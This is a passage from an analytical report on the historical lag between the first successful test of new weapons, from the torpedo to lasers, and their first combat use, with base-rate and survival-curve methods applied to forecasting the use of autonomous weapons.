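# How quickly new weapons are first used in war: base rates and what they imply for autonomous weapons

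## What counts as a new weapon, as available, and as first used?

Countries have differed greatly in how long they waited before using a new weapon in war. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test. Hydrogen bombs have existed since the 1950s, and several states have built large numbers of them, but nobody has used one in war. The time from a working weapon to its first use, if it has been used at all, also differs among tanks, poison gases, guided missiles, lasers and armed drones.

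If most new weapons were used in combat within a few years of first working, that is some reason to expect the same of fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Reports of their first use have already appeared, so part of the forecast is now how soon single trials will turn into *routine use*, meaning repeated use as a normal part of operations.

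How quickly a weapon is first used depends heavily on how "new," "available" and "first used" are defined. By reasonable ways of counting, the atomic bomb took five days, three weeks or more than five years to be used in war.

### Forecasting from past cases

A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. When a doctor tells a patient how long people with the same illness usually live, that figure is a base rate, and those people are the reference class.

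The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, explains the idea with a story from the 1970s, when he led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could recall no team finishing in less than seven years or more than ten. Fox already knew this when he made his own estimate, which was still in line with everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

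Kahneman's *inside view* is a forecast from the details of the case in hand, here the plan, the chapters already written and the people in the room. The *outside view* is a forecast from how similar projects turned out. He concedes that the accuracy of Fox's figures was a fluke, and claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies when the reference class is properly chosen.

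Fox's answer also had two parts, the share of teams that never finished and the range of years the others took. Similarly, some weapons have a date of first use and others have never been used in war. A base rate that leaves out the unused weapons will make first use look faster than it was.

The distinction between the inside and outside views is older than those names. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, called them the "internal" and "external" approaches. It argued that the internal approach fails because intuition is bad at combining the chances of many possible disturbances. For example, a building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be substantial. The newer names were in print by 1993,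 when *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo) traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view.

Planners who take the inside view of a textbook or building project tend to underestimate how long it will take. Forecasts of whether an army will use a weapon have no such obvious bias. An analyst impressed by the weapon's power may expect use too soon, and one who has just read a list of legal and political obstacles may expect it too late. The general lesson of looking at other cases therefore applies to weapons better than the specific correction of adding more time.

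Nor does the outside view require anyone to throw away what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way of combining the two:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Estimate its average and its spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case in hand.
4. Judge how well such intuitions usually predict outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average accordingly.

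As a formula, with ρ for the predictability in step 4:

adjusted estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. Suppose the publisher could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Their rough conversion gives a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the adjusted forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The same calculation works for weapons. To use invented numbers, suppose comparable weapons took ten years on average to reach combat and an expert expects a particular one to take two. At a predictability of 0.6, the forecast becomes 5.2 years. If the expert's guesses are unrelated to outcomes, predictability is zero and the forecast stays at ten years.

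A companion formula gives the range around the forecast. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. With ρ at 0.4 that comes to 92 percent, so knowing a fair amount about one case narrows the range by only about 8 percent. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure, but planners still took up the underlying idea. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged planners in 2005 to use reference class forecasting alongside traditional methods, particularly for non-routine projects.

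The hard part is choosing the reference class. A new novel could be compared with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky write that the broadest class gives the best estimate of the spread of outcomes, but its members may have too little in common with the case. A narrow class is a more natural comparison, but its few members may not include an outcome like the one that occurs. "All weapons since 1900" is near the broad end, while "all weapons that choose their own targets" is near the narrow end and would have almost no members.

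Even if every important weapon is unique, as a sceptic might say, weapons can still be compared by the wait before first use. A tank and a nerve gas have almost nothing in common as objects, but for each of them one can ask when it first worked and when, if ever, somebody used it. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some questions belong to no class, such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia, but they suggest getting round the problem by changing the quantity one forecasts. For example, development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets.

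"Outside view" has since picked up looser meanings, according to LessWrong, a discussion site where forecasters often use the term. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* describes Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 proposal to drop both "inside view" and "outside view" as ambiguous. Below, "outside view" has its narrow meaning of an estimate based on a class of similar past cases.

### When the clock starts and when it stops

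The *demonstration date* is the date of the first successful full test of a usable weapon. The *fielding date* is the date a military unit first held the weapon ready for use. *First combat use* is the first time anyone used the weapon against an enemy in armed conflict, whether or not it worked. The *lag* is the time from the demonstration date to first combat use, unless the text says it is measured from the fielding date.

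The atomic bomb is an awkward case despite its unusually good records, because there were two designs. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* describes both. Little Boy, dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, used uranium. Fat Man, dropped on Nagasaki three days later, used plutonium and was a weaponized version of the device the laboratory exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in the Trinity test. The 21 days from Trinity to Hiroshima therefore separate the test of one design from the use of the other.

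Counting from the fielding date shortens this lag to five days. Little Boy was ready for use on the Pacific island of Tinian by 1 August, according to the US Department of Energy's *Assembling and Delivering the Uranium Bomb*. Cloudy weather over the first four days of the month was unsuitable for the attack and accounts for most of the remaining lag.

One can also start much earlier. In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, argued in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) that a bomb was feasible if someone could separate out uranium's rare light isotope. They estimated that about a pound of it would be enough, and described how to build the bomb in parts that a mechanism would bring together at the moment of firing. The bombing of Hiroshima came about five years and five months later. This is a defensible starting point because the memorandum helped start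 the British and American bomb projects, as the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry for *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* notes.

| Starting point | Date | Time to first combat use |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on feasibility | March 1940 | about 5 years 5 months |
| First full nuclear test (demonstration date) | 16 July 1945 | 21 days |
| Little Boy ready on Tinian (fielding date) | 1 August 1945 | 5 days |

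Most of the five years in the long count went on finding out whether the physicists were right, producing the material and designing the weapon. Frisch and Peierls themselves thought that separating enough uranium would take several months "in the most favourable circumstances". The long count would be useful to a government wondering whether to start a weapons program. But to measure how long a finished weapon sits unused, the count should start when the weapon works, which is why the demonstration date comes first here. Test dates are also usually on record, whereas when a weapon first became an idea is mostly a matter of opinion.

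Even the demonstration date takes some judgment. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, points out that Los Alamos tested every component of the uranium bomb but never ran a full-scale nuclear explosion of that design, because the scientists thought their experiments left no doubt that it would work. Strictly, then, Little Boy's first full test was at Hiroshima, and its lag was zero. Fat Man's lag was 24 days, counted from the Trinity test, though the Trinity device was arguably not quite a usable weapon. It is more sensible to date the atomic bomb as a class, from the first proof that such a bomb explodes, which gives a lag of 21 days. The choice of date changes the bomb's lag by a few weeks at most, but it can change the lag by years for weapons that went through many prototypes.

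First combat use may be a failure, a one-off or an experiment, and it can come long before anyone knows what the weapon is good for. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck define a military innovation as a change in the conduct of warfare meant to increase a military's ability to generate power. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy*, a summary of their work, illustrates this with the aircraft carrier. The British Navy had a carrier, HMS Furious, in 1917, but navies worked out how to use carriers to full effect only through planning and experiments between the wars, when American naval thinkers came to see the ship as a mobile airfield instead of a spotter for the battleships. Lags to first combat use don't measure that slower process. They will tend to be much shorter than lags to routine use, so quoting one as the other would be badly misleading.

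### New class, new model, new function

An air force that replaces a bomb with a larger one keeps the same aircraft, crews and targets, and faces no new legal questions. An army adopting the tank in 1916, by contrast, had to raise units, train crews and invent tactics. There is no reason to expect these two weapons to take equally long to reach a battlefield. The larger bomb might be used in the next raid because nothing stands in its way, or it might go unused for years because the old bomb is good enough.

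Upgrades are also far more common than new classes. If a list held 20 new classes of weapon and 200 improved models, its base rate would mostly reflect the improved models.

Autonomy fits neither description. A loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area and dives on a target, can keep its airframe and warhead while new software chooses the target instead of the operator. The drone may look the same from outside. Lawyers already treat this sort of change as significant. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes among the weapons to review an existing one "that is modified in a way that alters its function".

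The legal test covers more weapons than a forecaster needs. Lawand's list also includes weapons that are new only to the state buying them, and approved weapons that are later modified. For a base rate of first use, a weapon has to be new to the world.

Throughout this report, new classes and new functions count as new weapons, but ordinary upgrades do not. The list includes a few upgrades, marked as comparison rows, to show how a weapon fares when little about it is new. Some cases are borderline, and sorting them differently would change the numbers somewhat.

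Horowitz argues that artificial intelligence is closer to an enabling technology, such as the combustion engine or electricity, than to a specific weapon, and in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* he called the search for an AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon the wrong way to think about it. This seems right, at least for dating first use. "AI" is too broad to date as a new weapon, just as nobody can usefully say when the combustion engine first saw combat, though they can for the tank. Selecting and attacking targets without a further human decision is specific enough to have a first use, even if people outside the unit involved may struggle to establish when it happened.

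### Opportunity and restraint

If a country tests a new anti-ship missile and then spends thirty years at peace, we can't tell from the missile's disuse whether anyone was reluctant to use it. The same is true if the country spends those years fighting guerrillas who have no ships.

An *opportunity* is a period in which a holder of the weapon is at war with an enemy against whom it would be useful. *Restraint* is non-use of an available weapon despite opportunity. Years without opportunity belong in the record because they help explain why some lags are long, but they are very weak evidence that a weapon is taboo or that its holders have found a way to keep it out of war. Opportunity also matters for interpreting the atomic bomb's 21-day lag. The United States was already at war with Japan when it carried out the Trinity test, and if the test had come a year later, the lag would probably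 have been very different.

The weak point in the definition is the word "useful". If leaving a weapon in storage counts as proof that it wasn't useful, every case of non-use becomes a lack of opportunity, and none can count as restraint. A fairer test is whether the holder was using other means to attack the kind of target the weapon was built to hit. If so, the holder had an opportunity to use the weapon, and any reasons for holding back (law, conscience, fear of retaliation, a wish to keep the weapon secret) are reasons for restraint. This test still takes judgment, and historians will disagree about particular wars.

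In this report, a weapon that a state builds as a deterrent and only ever threatens to use counts as unused, however much the threat achieves. Frisch and Peierls saw this purpose for the atomic bomb in 1940. They thought it would be practically irresistible, but that it probably could not be used without killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain. They still thought Britain should start production, even if it never intended to attack with the bomb, because the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of using a British one.

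## How long did new weapons wait before their first use?

In a list of 26 new weapons, half of those that countries have used in war reached combat within about two years of first working. The oldest weapon on the list is a hand-cranked machine gun from the American Civil War, and the newest are the lasers that Israel fired at drones in 2024. The waits range from 20 days for chlorine gas to about 45 years for nerve agents. Six other weapons on the list have existed for more than 20 years, but no state is known to have used them in war.

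### The list

The list follows the definitions above, and the country that first tested a weapon may not be the one that first used it. For the aeroplane as a bomber, the wait is counted from January 1911, when an American crew first dropped a live bomb from one, rather than from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. For the jet fighter, the stealth aircraft and the attack helicopter, it is counted from the first flight. This makes the wait slightly longer, since an aircraft that has just flown is usually months or years from being able to fight.

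A dagger marks a date that historians dispute or that would change by a year or more under another reasonable definition. Where a row gives only a year, the lag is accurate to within about a year.

| Weapon | Demonstration date | Fielding date | First combat use | First user | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-cranked machine gun (Agar) | mid-1861 | winter 1861–62 | early 1862† | United States | under 1 year |
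| Self-propelled torpedo (Whitehead) | late 1868 | about 1874 | May 1877† | Britain | 8½ years |
| Automatic machine gun (Maxim) | Oct 1884 | 1889 | Nov 1887† | Britain | 3 years |
| Aeroplane as bomber | Jan 1911 | Oct 1911 | Nov 1911 | Italy | 10 months |
| Chlorine gas cloud | Apr 1915 | Apr 1915 | Apr 1915 | Germany | 20 days |
| Tank | Jan 1916 | summer 1916 | Sep 1916 | Britain | 7½ months |
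| Shoulder-fired anti-tank rocket (bazooka) | May 1942 | autumn 1942 | Nov 1942 | United States | 6 months |
| Proximity fuze (sets off a shell near its target) | Aug 1942 | late 1942 | Jan 1943 | United States | 5 months |
| Napalm | July 1942 | 1943 | Aug 1943† | United States | 1 year |
| Guided glide bomb (Hs 293) | Dec 1940 | mid-1943 | Aug 1943 | Germany | 2 years 8 months |
| V-1 flying bomb | Dec 1942 | 1944 | June 1944 | Germany | 1½ years |
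| V-2 ballistic missile | Oct 1942 | 1944 | Sep 1944 | Germany | 1 year 11 months |
| Jet fighter (Me 262) | July 1942 | spring 1944 | July 1944 | Germany | 2 years |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Aug 1945 | Aug 1945 | United States | 21 days |
| Nerve agents | about 1939† | 1942 | 1984 | Iraq | about 45 years |
| Heat-seeking air-to-air missile (Sidewinder) | Sep 1953 | 1956 | Sep 1958 | Taiwan | 5 years |
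| Surface-to-air missile (S-75) | 1957 | Dec 1957 | Oct 1959 | China | about 2 years |
| Anti-ship missile fired from a boat (Styx) | 1957 | 1960 | Oct 1967 | Egypt | about 10 years |
| Dedicated attack helicopter (AH-1) | Sep 1965 | 1967 | Sep 1967 | United States | 2 years |
| Laser-guided bomb | Apr 1965 | 1968 | May 1968 | United States | 3 years |
| Precision cruise missile (Tomahawk) | 1976 | 1983 | Jan 1991 | United States | 15 years |
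| Stealth attack aircraft (F-117) | June 1981 | Oct 1983 | Dec 1989 | United States | 8½ years |
| Satellite-guided bomb | 1993† | 1997–98 | Mar 1999 | United States | 6 years |
| Drone firing guided missiles (Predator) | Feb 2001 | autumn 2001 | Oct 2001† | United States | 8 months |
| Air-launched ballistic missile (Kinzhal) | late 2017 | Dec 2017 | Mar 2022† | Russia | 4 years |
| High-energy laser | 2009† | 2014 | 2024† | Israel | 15 years |

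The remaining rows cover two oversized bombs, which are upgrades included for comparison, and six weapons that no state is known to have used in war by December 2026.

| Weapon | Demonstration date | Fielding date | First combat use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAB, a ten-tonne American blast bomb (comparison) | Mar 2003 | 2003 | Apr 2017, Afghanistan | 14 years |
| Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a bunker-busting bomb (comparison) | 2007 | 2011 | June 2025, Iran | 18 years |
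| Thermonuclear bomb | 1954 | 1954 | none | 72 years so far |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Aug 1957 | 1959 | none | 69 years so far |
| Neutron warhead | 1963 | mid-1970s | none | 63 years so far |
| Anti-satellite weapon that destroys its target | 1968 | 1970s | none | 58 years so far |
| Laser built to blind people | by 1995 | unclear | none confirmed | 31 years so far |
| Active Denial System, which heats skin with millimetre waves | about 2004 | 2010 | none | 22 years so far |

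The table leaves out Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Its wait has no clear start date because nobody has published when it was first tested successfully. Its use also doesn't count as combat use as defined here, because Iran was not openly at war with its attackers.

### Rows that could be dated differently

The choice of starting point matters most for the high-energy laser. The US Air Force shot down a drone with a laser in 1973, but the equipment was far too bulky to take to war. Counting from then, the wait was about 51 years. The table instead starts in 2009, when a forerunner of the laser that the US Navy later mounted on a ship shot down several drones in a test. It ends with Israel's use of a laser in 2024, which Israel made public the following year. A Turkish-made laser reportedly destroyed a drone in Libya in 2019, which would cut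 the table's wait to ten years.

Several other rows depend on how narrowly one describes the weapon. American troops fired napalm from flame-throwers in 1943, but aircraft did not drop napalm bombs until 1944. The Predator was new as a reusable drone that fired guided missiles, but the US Navy flew explosive-laden drones into Japanese targets in 1944, and Iran reportedly fitted rockets to small drones in the 1980s. Kinzhal is arguably an upgrade, since Russia developed it from a ground-launched missile it already had. Leaving it out would hardly change the figures below.

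The torpedo's wait before first use depends on whether the count starts at its invention or its demonstration. *Torpedoes and Their Impact on Naval Warfare* (Burke 2017) describes the trials in which the engineer Robert Whitehead tried to sell his weapon to the Austrian navy. Whitehead had built his first torpedo in 1866, but it would not hold its depth. In the October 1868 trials, about half the torpedoes passed under the target ship, and only 16 percent ran at a depth that would have hit it. Whitehead asked for three more weeks, added a pendulum that sensed when the torpedo was tilting up or down, and reduced the depth error to within six inches. The table therefore gives late 1868 as the demonstration date. Counting from the 1866 invention would add about two years to the wait.

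Navies bought the torpedo quickly. Britain signed a contract in April 1871, and France, Germany and Italy had followed by 1873. The British frigate *Shah* fired the first one in combat on 29 May 1877, at the *Huáscar*, a Peruvian warship that rebels had seized and used to attack merchant ships. The *Huáscar* turned away and the torpedo missed.

The lag would be much longer if it were measured to the first success. Russia reported sinking a Turkish ship with torpedoes on 25 January 1878, but the Turkish naval staff never admitted the loss. According to Burke, the first undisputed sinking of a major warship by a Whitehead torpedo came in April 1891, in a Chilean civil war. Navies first used torpedoes in significant numbers in the war between China and Japan in 1894–95. The torpedo took about eight and a half years to be fired at an enemy, over 22 to sink a major warship beyond dispute, and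 roughly 26 to become anything like a normal part of a war. Burke was a torpedo engineer, not a historian, and the US Navy published his manuscript after his death without references. The evidence for the 1877 shot is good enough to use, though some of the details are probably folklore.

The record is less clear for the Maxim gun, the first fully automatic machine gun. Hiram Maxim showed a prototype to guests in October 1884. The table dates first use to November 1887, when a British expedition attacked the Yoni, a people in what is now Sierra Leone, and took their stronghold at Robari. At least two other dates are in circulation, including 21 November 1888, which the military history blog Weapons and Warfare gives for the same battle. That date cannot be right, and is presumably a year late, because on 2 March 1888 a New Zealand newspaper had already reported the capture of Robari. The article,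 preserved as Papers Past's *The British in Africa*, describes the sailors' shellfire but does not mention a Maxim gun, so the evidence for first use in 1887 comes from other accounts.

The RGJ Museum, a British regimental museum, dates the gun's first use by British forces later still, to the Matabele War of 1893–94 in southern Africa. But another newspaper item from early 1889, Papers Past's *The Maxim Gun*, reports that police in Sierra Leone, led by an English commander, killed 130 people in an engagement in which they used a new Maxim gun. This undermines the museum's date, at least for forces under British command. The lag is about three years, a little over four, or about nine, depending on the account. Three is the best supported, but not by a wide margin.

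The Maxim gun also saw combat before the British Army adopted it for regular use. According to the museum, the army ordered 120 guns in October 1888 and ran its first training course in 1889. An expedition can buy one gun and take it along well before its army adopts the weapon.

### How long the waits were

Among the 26 weapons that countries have used, the median lag before first use is two years, and the middle half of the lags lie between ten months and six years. The mean is about 5.4 years, but nerve agents alone account for a third of the total lag, so the median is the better guide to a typical case.

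| Used in war within | Of the 26 used weapons | Of all 32, including the six unused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 (31%) | 25% |
| 5 years | 18 (69%) | 56% |
| 10 years | 22 (85%) | 69% |

Forecasts should use the right-hand column. Adding the six unused weapons raises the median from two years to about three. This simple count works only because all six have gone unused for more than ten years. Weapons with shorter histories require a survival curve, which estimates the share still unused after each number of years.

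The percentages are sensitive to the exact thresholds. The Sidewinder missed the five-year mark by 13 days, and the Styx was almost exactly at the ten-year mark. Moving one weapon across a threshold changes the percentage in the first column by about four points.

The lags are much shorter when counted from the fielding date. Sixteen of the 26 weapons saw combat within a year of a unit having them ready, or before regular units had them. For most weapons, then, the longer part of the wait came between the first successful test and fielding. The exceptions are nerve agents, which Germany held for the last years of the Second World War without using, and five Cold War or later weapons that were in service for years before seeing combat: the Styx, the Tomahawk, the F-117, Kinzhal and the laser.

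Fielding dates are weaker evidence than test dates, though. In a war, commanders often get a weapon because they plan to use it that week, so a short gap between fielding and use may show only that nobody fielded it until it was needed.

The two comparison bombs waited 14 and 18 years, longer than 23 of the 26 new weapons. They are poor evidence about upgrades in general because the United States built both for unusual targets, and people remember them because the wait was so long and the first use so public. An improved bomb that replaced an older one within a month would not come to mind as an example.

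### Have the waits become shorter?

The list gives no sign that they have. Grouped by the date of the first successful test, the median lag was:

- about two years for the four weapons tested before 1914
- just over one year for the 11 tested from 1914 to 1945
- about five years for the seven tested from 1946 to 1991
- about five years for the four tested since 1991.

Almost all the weapons in the 1914–45 group had their first tests during a world war, so their holders had an enemy to use them on as soon as they worked. A country at peace with a working missile in 1957 could not use it in combat until it went to war. The longer lags after 1945 are therefore weak evidence that armies became slower or more scrupulous.

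The groups since 1945 are also tiny, and the recent one is biased towards short lags. It includes a weapon first tested in 2015 only if somebody used it within 11 years, and it leaves out weapons that will first see combat later. So if anything, the true figure for recent weapons is longer than five years. The Predator took only eight months, so fast use still happens, but the other three weapons in its group took between four and 15 years.

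The Second World War also strongly affects the overall figures, since nine of the 26 weapons had their first successful test between 1939 and 1945. Without them, the median wait among weapons that were used rises from two years to about three. This adjustment is reasonable when forecasting a weapon developed outside a world war, but it is small compared with the spread of the individual cases.

### Checking the list against one made for another purpose

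A list of famous weapons is likely to be biased, because weapons often become famous by being used. Comparing it with a list made by people who were not interested in first use would help correct for this. There seems to be no published dataset of the time between a weapon's first test and its first combat use. The closest is the Arms Technology Data of the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort to collect statistics on wars and states. The dataset records the year each country acquired each of a set of weapons from 1816 to 2023.

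The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender built the dataset. In *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025), they explain how they chose the original 29 technologies in seven categories, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. They included only conventional weapons used offensively. They left out naval weapons, which matter little to landlocked countries. They also left out weapons that governments rarely use at home, such as ballistic missiles, because their original aim was to study repression. They counted an improvement within an existing category only if it was widely used and substantially better on measures such as range, reliability or rate of fire. Danish military historians and officers helped with the selection.

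The list has since grown to 31 technologies in version 1.1, according to the Correlates of War Project's *Data Sets* page. The published article, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), describes eight categories, which now include ballistic missiles.

Seven of the 26 weapons above that were used in war also appear in the 29: the hand-cranked and automatic machine guns, the early military aircraft, the tank, the jet fighter, the attack helicopter and the armed drone. All seven were used in combat within about three years of their first successful test, with a median lag of ten months. Most of the remaining technologies are improved models, such as four later generations of tank and five other generations of fighter aircraft.

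A base rate built only from that selection would give considerably shorter waits than the one given here, mostly because of what Hariri and Wingender left out. They excluded naval weapons, including the torpedo and the Styx, and unconventional weapons, including nuclear and chemical weapons, which had some of the longest waits. Their data record possession, so a weapon that armies bought but never fired could still appear, but one that few armies wanted probably would not. The list above probably has a weaker form of the same bias, since it is easy to forget a weapon that worked in a test in 1925 and was never used. The true median wait for all weapons that ever passed a test is therefore likely to be longer than three years, perhaps much longer.

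The data also can't be used to fill in the missing dates, because a state "uses" a technology in this dataset when its military or police are armed with it, whether or not anybody has fired it. For example, Hariri and Wingender date the armed drone's introduction to 1995, with the Predator, but the Predator was then a reconnaissance aircraft and first launched a missile in 2001. Measured from 1995, the armed drone's lag would be more than six years instead of eight months.

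The needle gun, the first practical breech-loading rifle, is another example of how far apart these dates can be. Prussia accepted it for service in 1841 but did not issue it to soldiers until 1848. Other countries mostly held back until they had seen Prussia beat the Danes with it in 1864 and the Austrians in 1866. By 1870 only a few states lacked breech-loading rifles. A forecast of how widely a new weapon will spread may therefore depend heavily on what happens in its first few battles.

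### War, neighbours and the speed of acquisition

The Arms Technology Data are more useful on a different question: what makes countries acquire new weapons sooner. Hariri and Wingender measured the *adoption lag*, the number of years between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given country. Germany, for instance, adopted artillery with a recoil mechanism in 1904, six years after France, so its lag is six years. They then ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors at once. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

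adoption lag = country's baseline + weapon's baseline − (effects of the country's circumstances) + error

The weapon's baseline accounts for anything that makes a weapon spread slowly everywhere, such as a high price. The country's baseline, which appears only in the final version, accounts for anything that makes a country slow to adopt every weapon. With both baselines, the estimate compares a country with itself at different times, such as when it was at war and when it was not. The figures below are from the 2025 version, which covers 29 technologies, and show how many years sooner a country adopted a weapon when each circumstance applied.

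| Circumstance | On its own | Together with the other four | Also with country baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's introduction | 4.67 | 2.80 | 2.49 |
| A neighbour adopted it within ten years | 7.01 | 3.86 | 3.20 |
| Above-median material capabilities | 7.31 | 4.68 | 1.09 |
| Above-median income per person | 6.31 | 4.45 | −0.34 |
| Democracy | 4.45 | 1.28 | −0.19 |

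Only war and a neighbour's adoption are still statistically significant in the last column. Hariri and Wingender do not conclude that wealth and size are unimportant. A rich country tends to stay rich, so its baseline absorbs most of the effect of wealth. The standard errors they report imply wide 95 percent ranges for the two significant estimates, roughly 0.7 to 4.3 years for war and 1.5 to 4.9 years for a neighbour's adoption.

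The war figure is hard to interpret. It counts a war at any time in the first ten years, so it includes countries that bought the weapon in year two and went to war in year eight. Some of them may have armed because they expected to fight, while for others having the weapon may have led to war. The calculation leaves out countries that never adopted the weapon, so it shows only how war relates to the timing of adoption among eventual adopters. Neighbours may also buy at similar times because they share a supplier or an ally, though Hariri and Wingender favour fear of each other as the explanation.

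Even with those reservations, the pattern fits the list of first uses, where the shortest waits cluster in the world wars. It also suggests that acquisition matters when forecasting first use. In seven of the 26 cases, the first country to use the weapon was not the first to test it successfully: the torpedo, the aeroplane as a bomber, nerve agents, the Sidewinder, the S-75, the Styx and the laser. The median wait was about eight and a half years for those seven and about two years for the rest.

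Part of that gap arises because the longer a weapon's developer leaves it unused, the more time other countries have to acquire it, so long waits and foreign first users will tend to go together whatever the cause of the delay. Still, some weapons are first used by countries that didn't develop them. The Soviet Union built the Styx missile, but Egypt, which had a war with Israel and a target in range, was the first to fire it in combat. Looking only at whether the inventor is likely to fight will therefore miss some first uses, and the more widely a weapon spreads, the more countries there are whose wars could lead to its first use.

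## How is a base rate worked out when some weapons were never used?

An average of the waits before first use leaves out weapons that have not been used in war, such as the hydrogen bomb, so it makes first use look faster than it is. In 1983, the average would have left out nerve agents. A year later, after Iraq first used them in war, the average would have included a wait of about 45 years.

Entering the hydrogen bomb at 72 years helps, but 72 is still too low because the wait isn't over. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes 825 women with ovarian cancer, 550 of whom had died by the end of the study. The other 275 are *censored cases*, meaning that the researchers have only a minimum survival time for each, which understates the true one. A weapon is censored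 in the same way if nobody had used it by the end of the observation period.

The usual remedy is the survival curve. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, trace the standard way of drawing one to a 1958 article by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier. Each time somebody uses one of the weapons for the first time, the analyst works out what fraction of the weapons then waiting remained unused, and multiplies all these fractions together:

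S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n), taken over every first use up to time t

Here S(t) is the share of weapons still unused after t years, d is the number first used at a given moment (nearly always one), and n is the number still unused and on record just before that moment. A censored weapon counts in n until its record ends. It never causes a drop in the curve, but it makes the drops before that point smaller.

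### Thirteen weapons, step by step

Thirteen weapons from the earlier list are enough to show the method. Armed forces have used nine of them: the tank, the atomic bomb, the armed Predator, the V-2, the Sidewinder, the Tomahawk, the F-117, the MOAB and nerve agents. Three are still unused: the thermonuclear bomb, the intercontinental missile and the anti-satellite weapon. The neutron warhead, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, left American service unused in about 1992, about 29 years after its first test. The earlier list counted its wait up to 2026 because France and China had also tested such designs, but this section stops the count at 29 years.

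| Weapon | Years waited | Still waiting just before | Share unused afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 0.06 | 13 | 92% |
| Tank | 0.6 | 12 | 85% |
| Armed Predator | 0.7 | 11 | 77% |
| V-2 | 1.9 | 10 | 69% |
| Sidewinder | 5.0 | 9 | 62% |
| F-117 | 8.5 | 8 | 54% |
| MOAB | 14.1 | 7 | 46% |
| Tomahawk | 15 | 6 | 38% |
| Neutron warhead (retired unused) | 29 | 5 | 38% |
| Nerve agents | 45 | 4 | 29% |
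| Anti-satellite weapon (unused) | 58 so far | 3 | 29% |
| Intercontinental missile (unused) | 69 so far | 2 | 29% |
| Thermonuclear bomb (unused) | 72 so far | 1 | 29% |

The curve shows the share of weapons still unused, and it starts at 100 percent. The atomic bomb had the shortest delay before first use of the 13 weapons, so its use lowers the share to 12/13, or 92 percent. The tank had the next shortest delay. Its use leaves 11 of the remaining 12 weapons unused, so the share becomes 12/13 × 11/12, or 85 percent. The calculation continues in the same way through the Tomahawk, after which 5 of the 13 remain.

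The median wait is about 14 years, the point where the MOAB's first use takes the curve below one half. Leaving out the four unused weapons and counting only the nine that were used would give a median of five years, almost two thirds shorter.

The curve depends mainly on the order of the waits, so small disputes over dates hardly matter. *Freedoms Flying Snake* puts the Sidewinder's first successful firing in September 1953, while Defense Media Network gives January 1954. Using the later date would move one drop in the curve four months to the left without changing its height.

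### What the retired warhead changes

The curve does not drop when the neutron warhead is retired, but the next drop is larger because one fewer weapon is being counted. If the warhead had not been retired, the count would have included five unused weapons when Iraq used nerve agents, and the curve would have fallen by a fifth, from 38 to 31 percent. With only four, it falls by a quarter, to 29 percent.

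The difference is small here, but the method relies on a doubtful assumption. Dropping the warhead from the count treats it as though its later chance of use would have matched that of the weapons still in service, but a dismantled weapon can't be used. Statisticians call retirement a *competing event* because it rules out the event being studied, first use in war.

Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, show the effect with five hip-replacement patients. One died after three years, one needed a repeat operation after five, one died after seven, and two were well after ten. The Kaplan-Meier method puts the ten-year risk of a repeat operation at one in four, or 25 percent, because four patients remained when the operation took place. The alternative, *cumulative incidence*, still counts the patient who had already died and gives one in five,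 or 20 percent. The gap tends to grow with time. Among 84,843 Danish hip replacements, Kaplan-Meier gave 4.3 percent after five years and 8.5 percent after ten, while cumulative incidence gave 4.1 and 7.2 percent.

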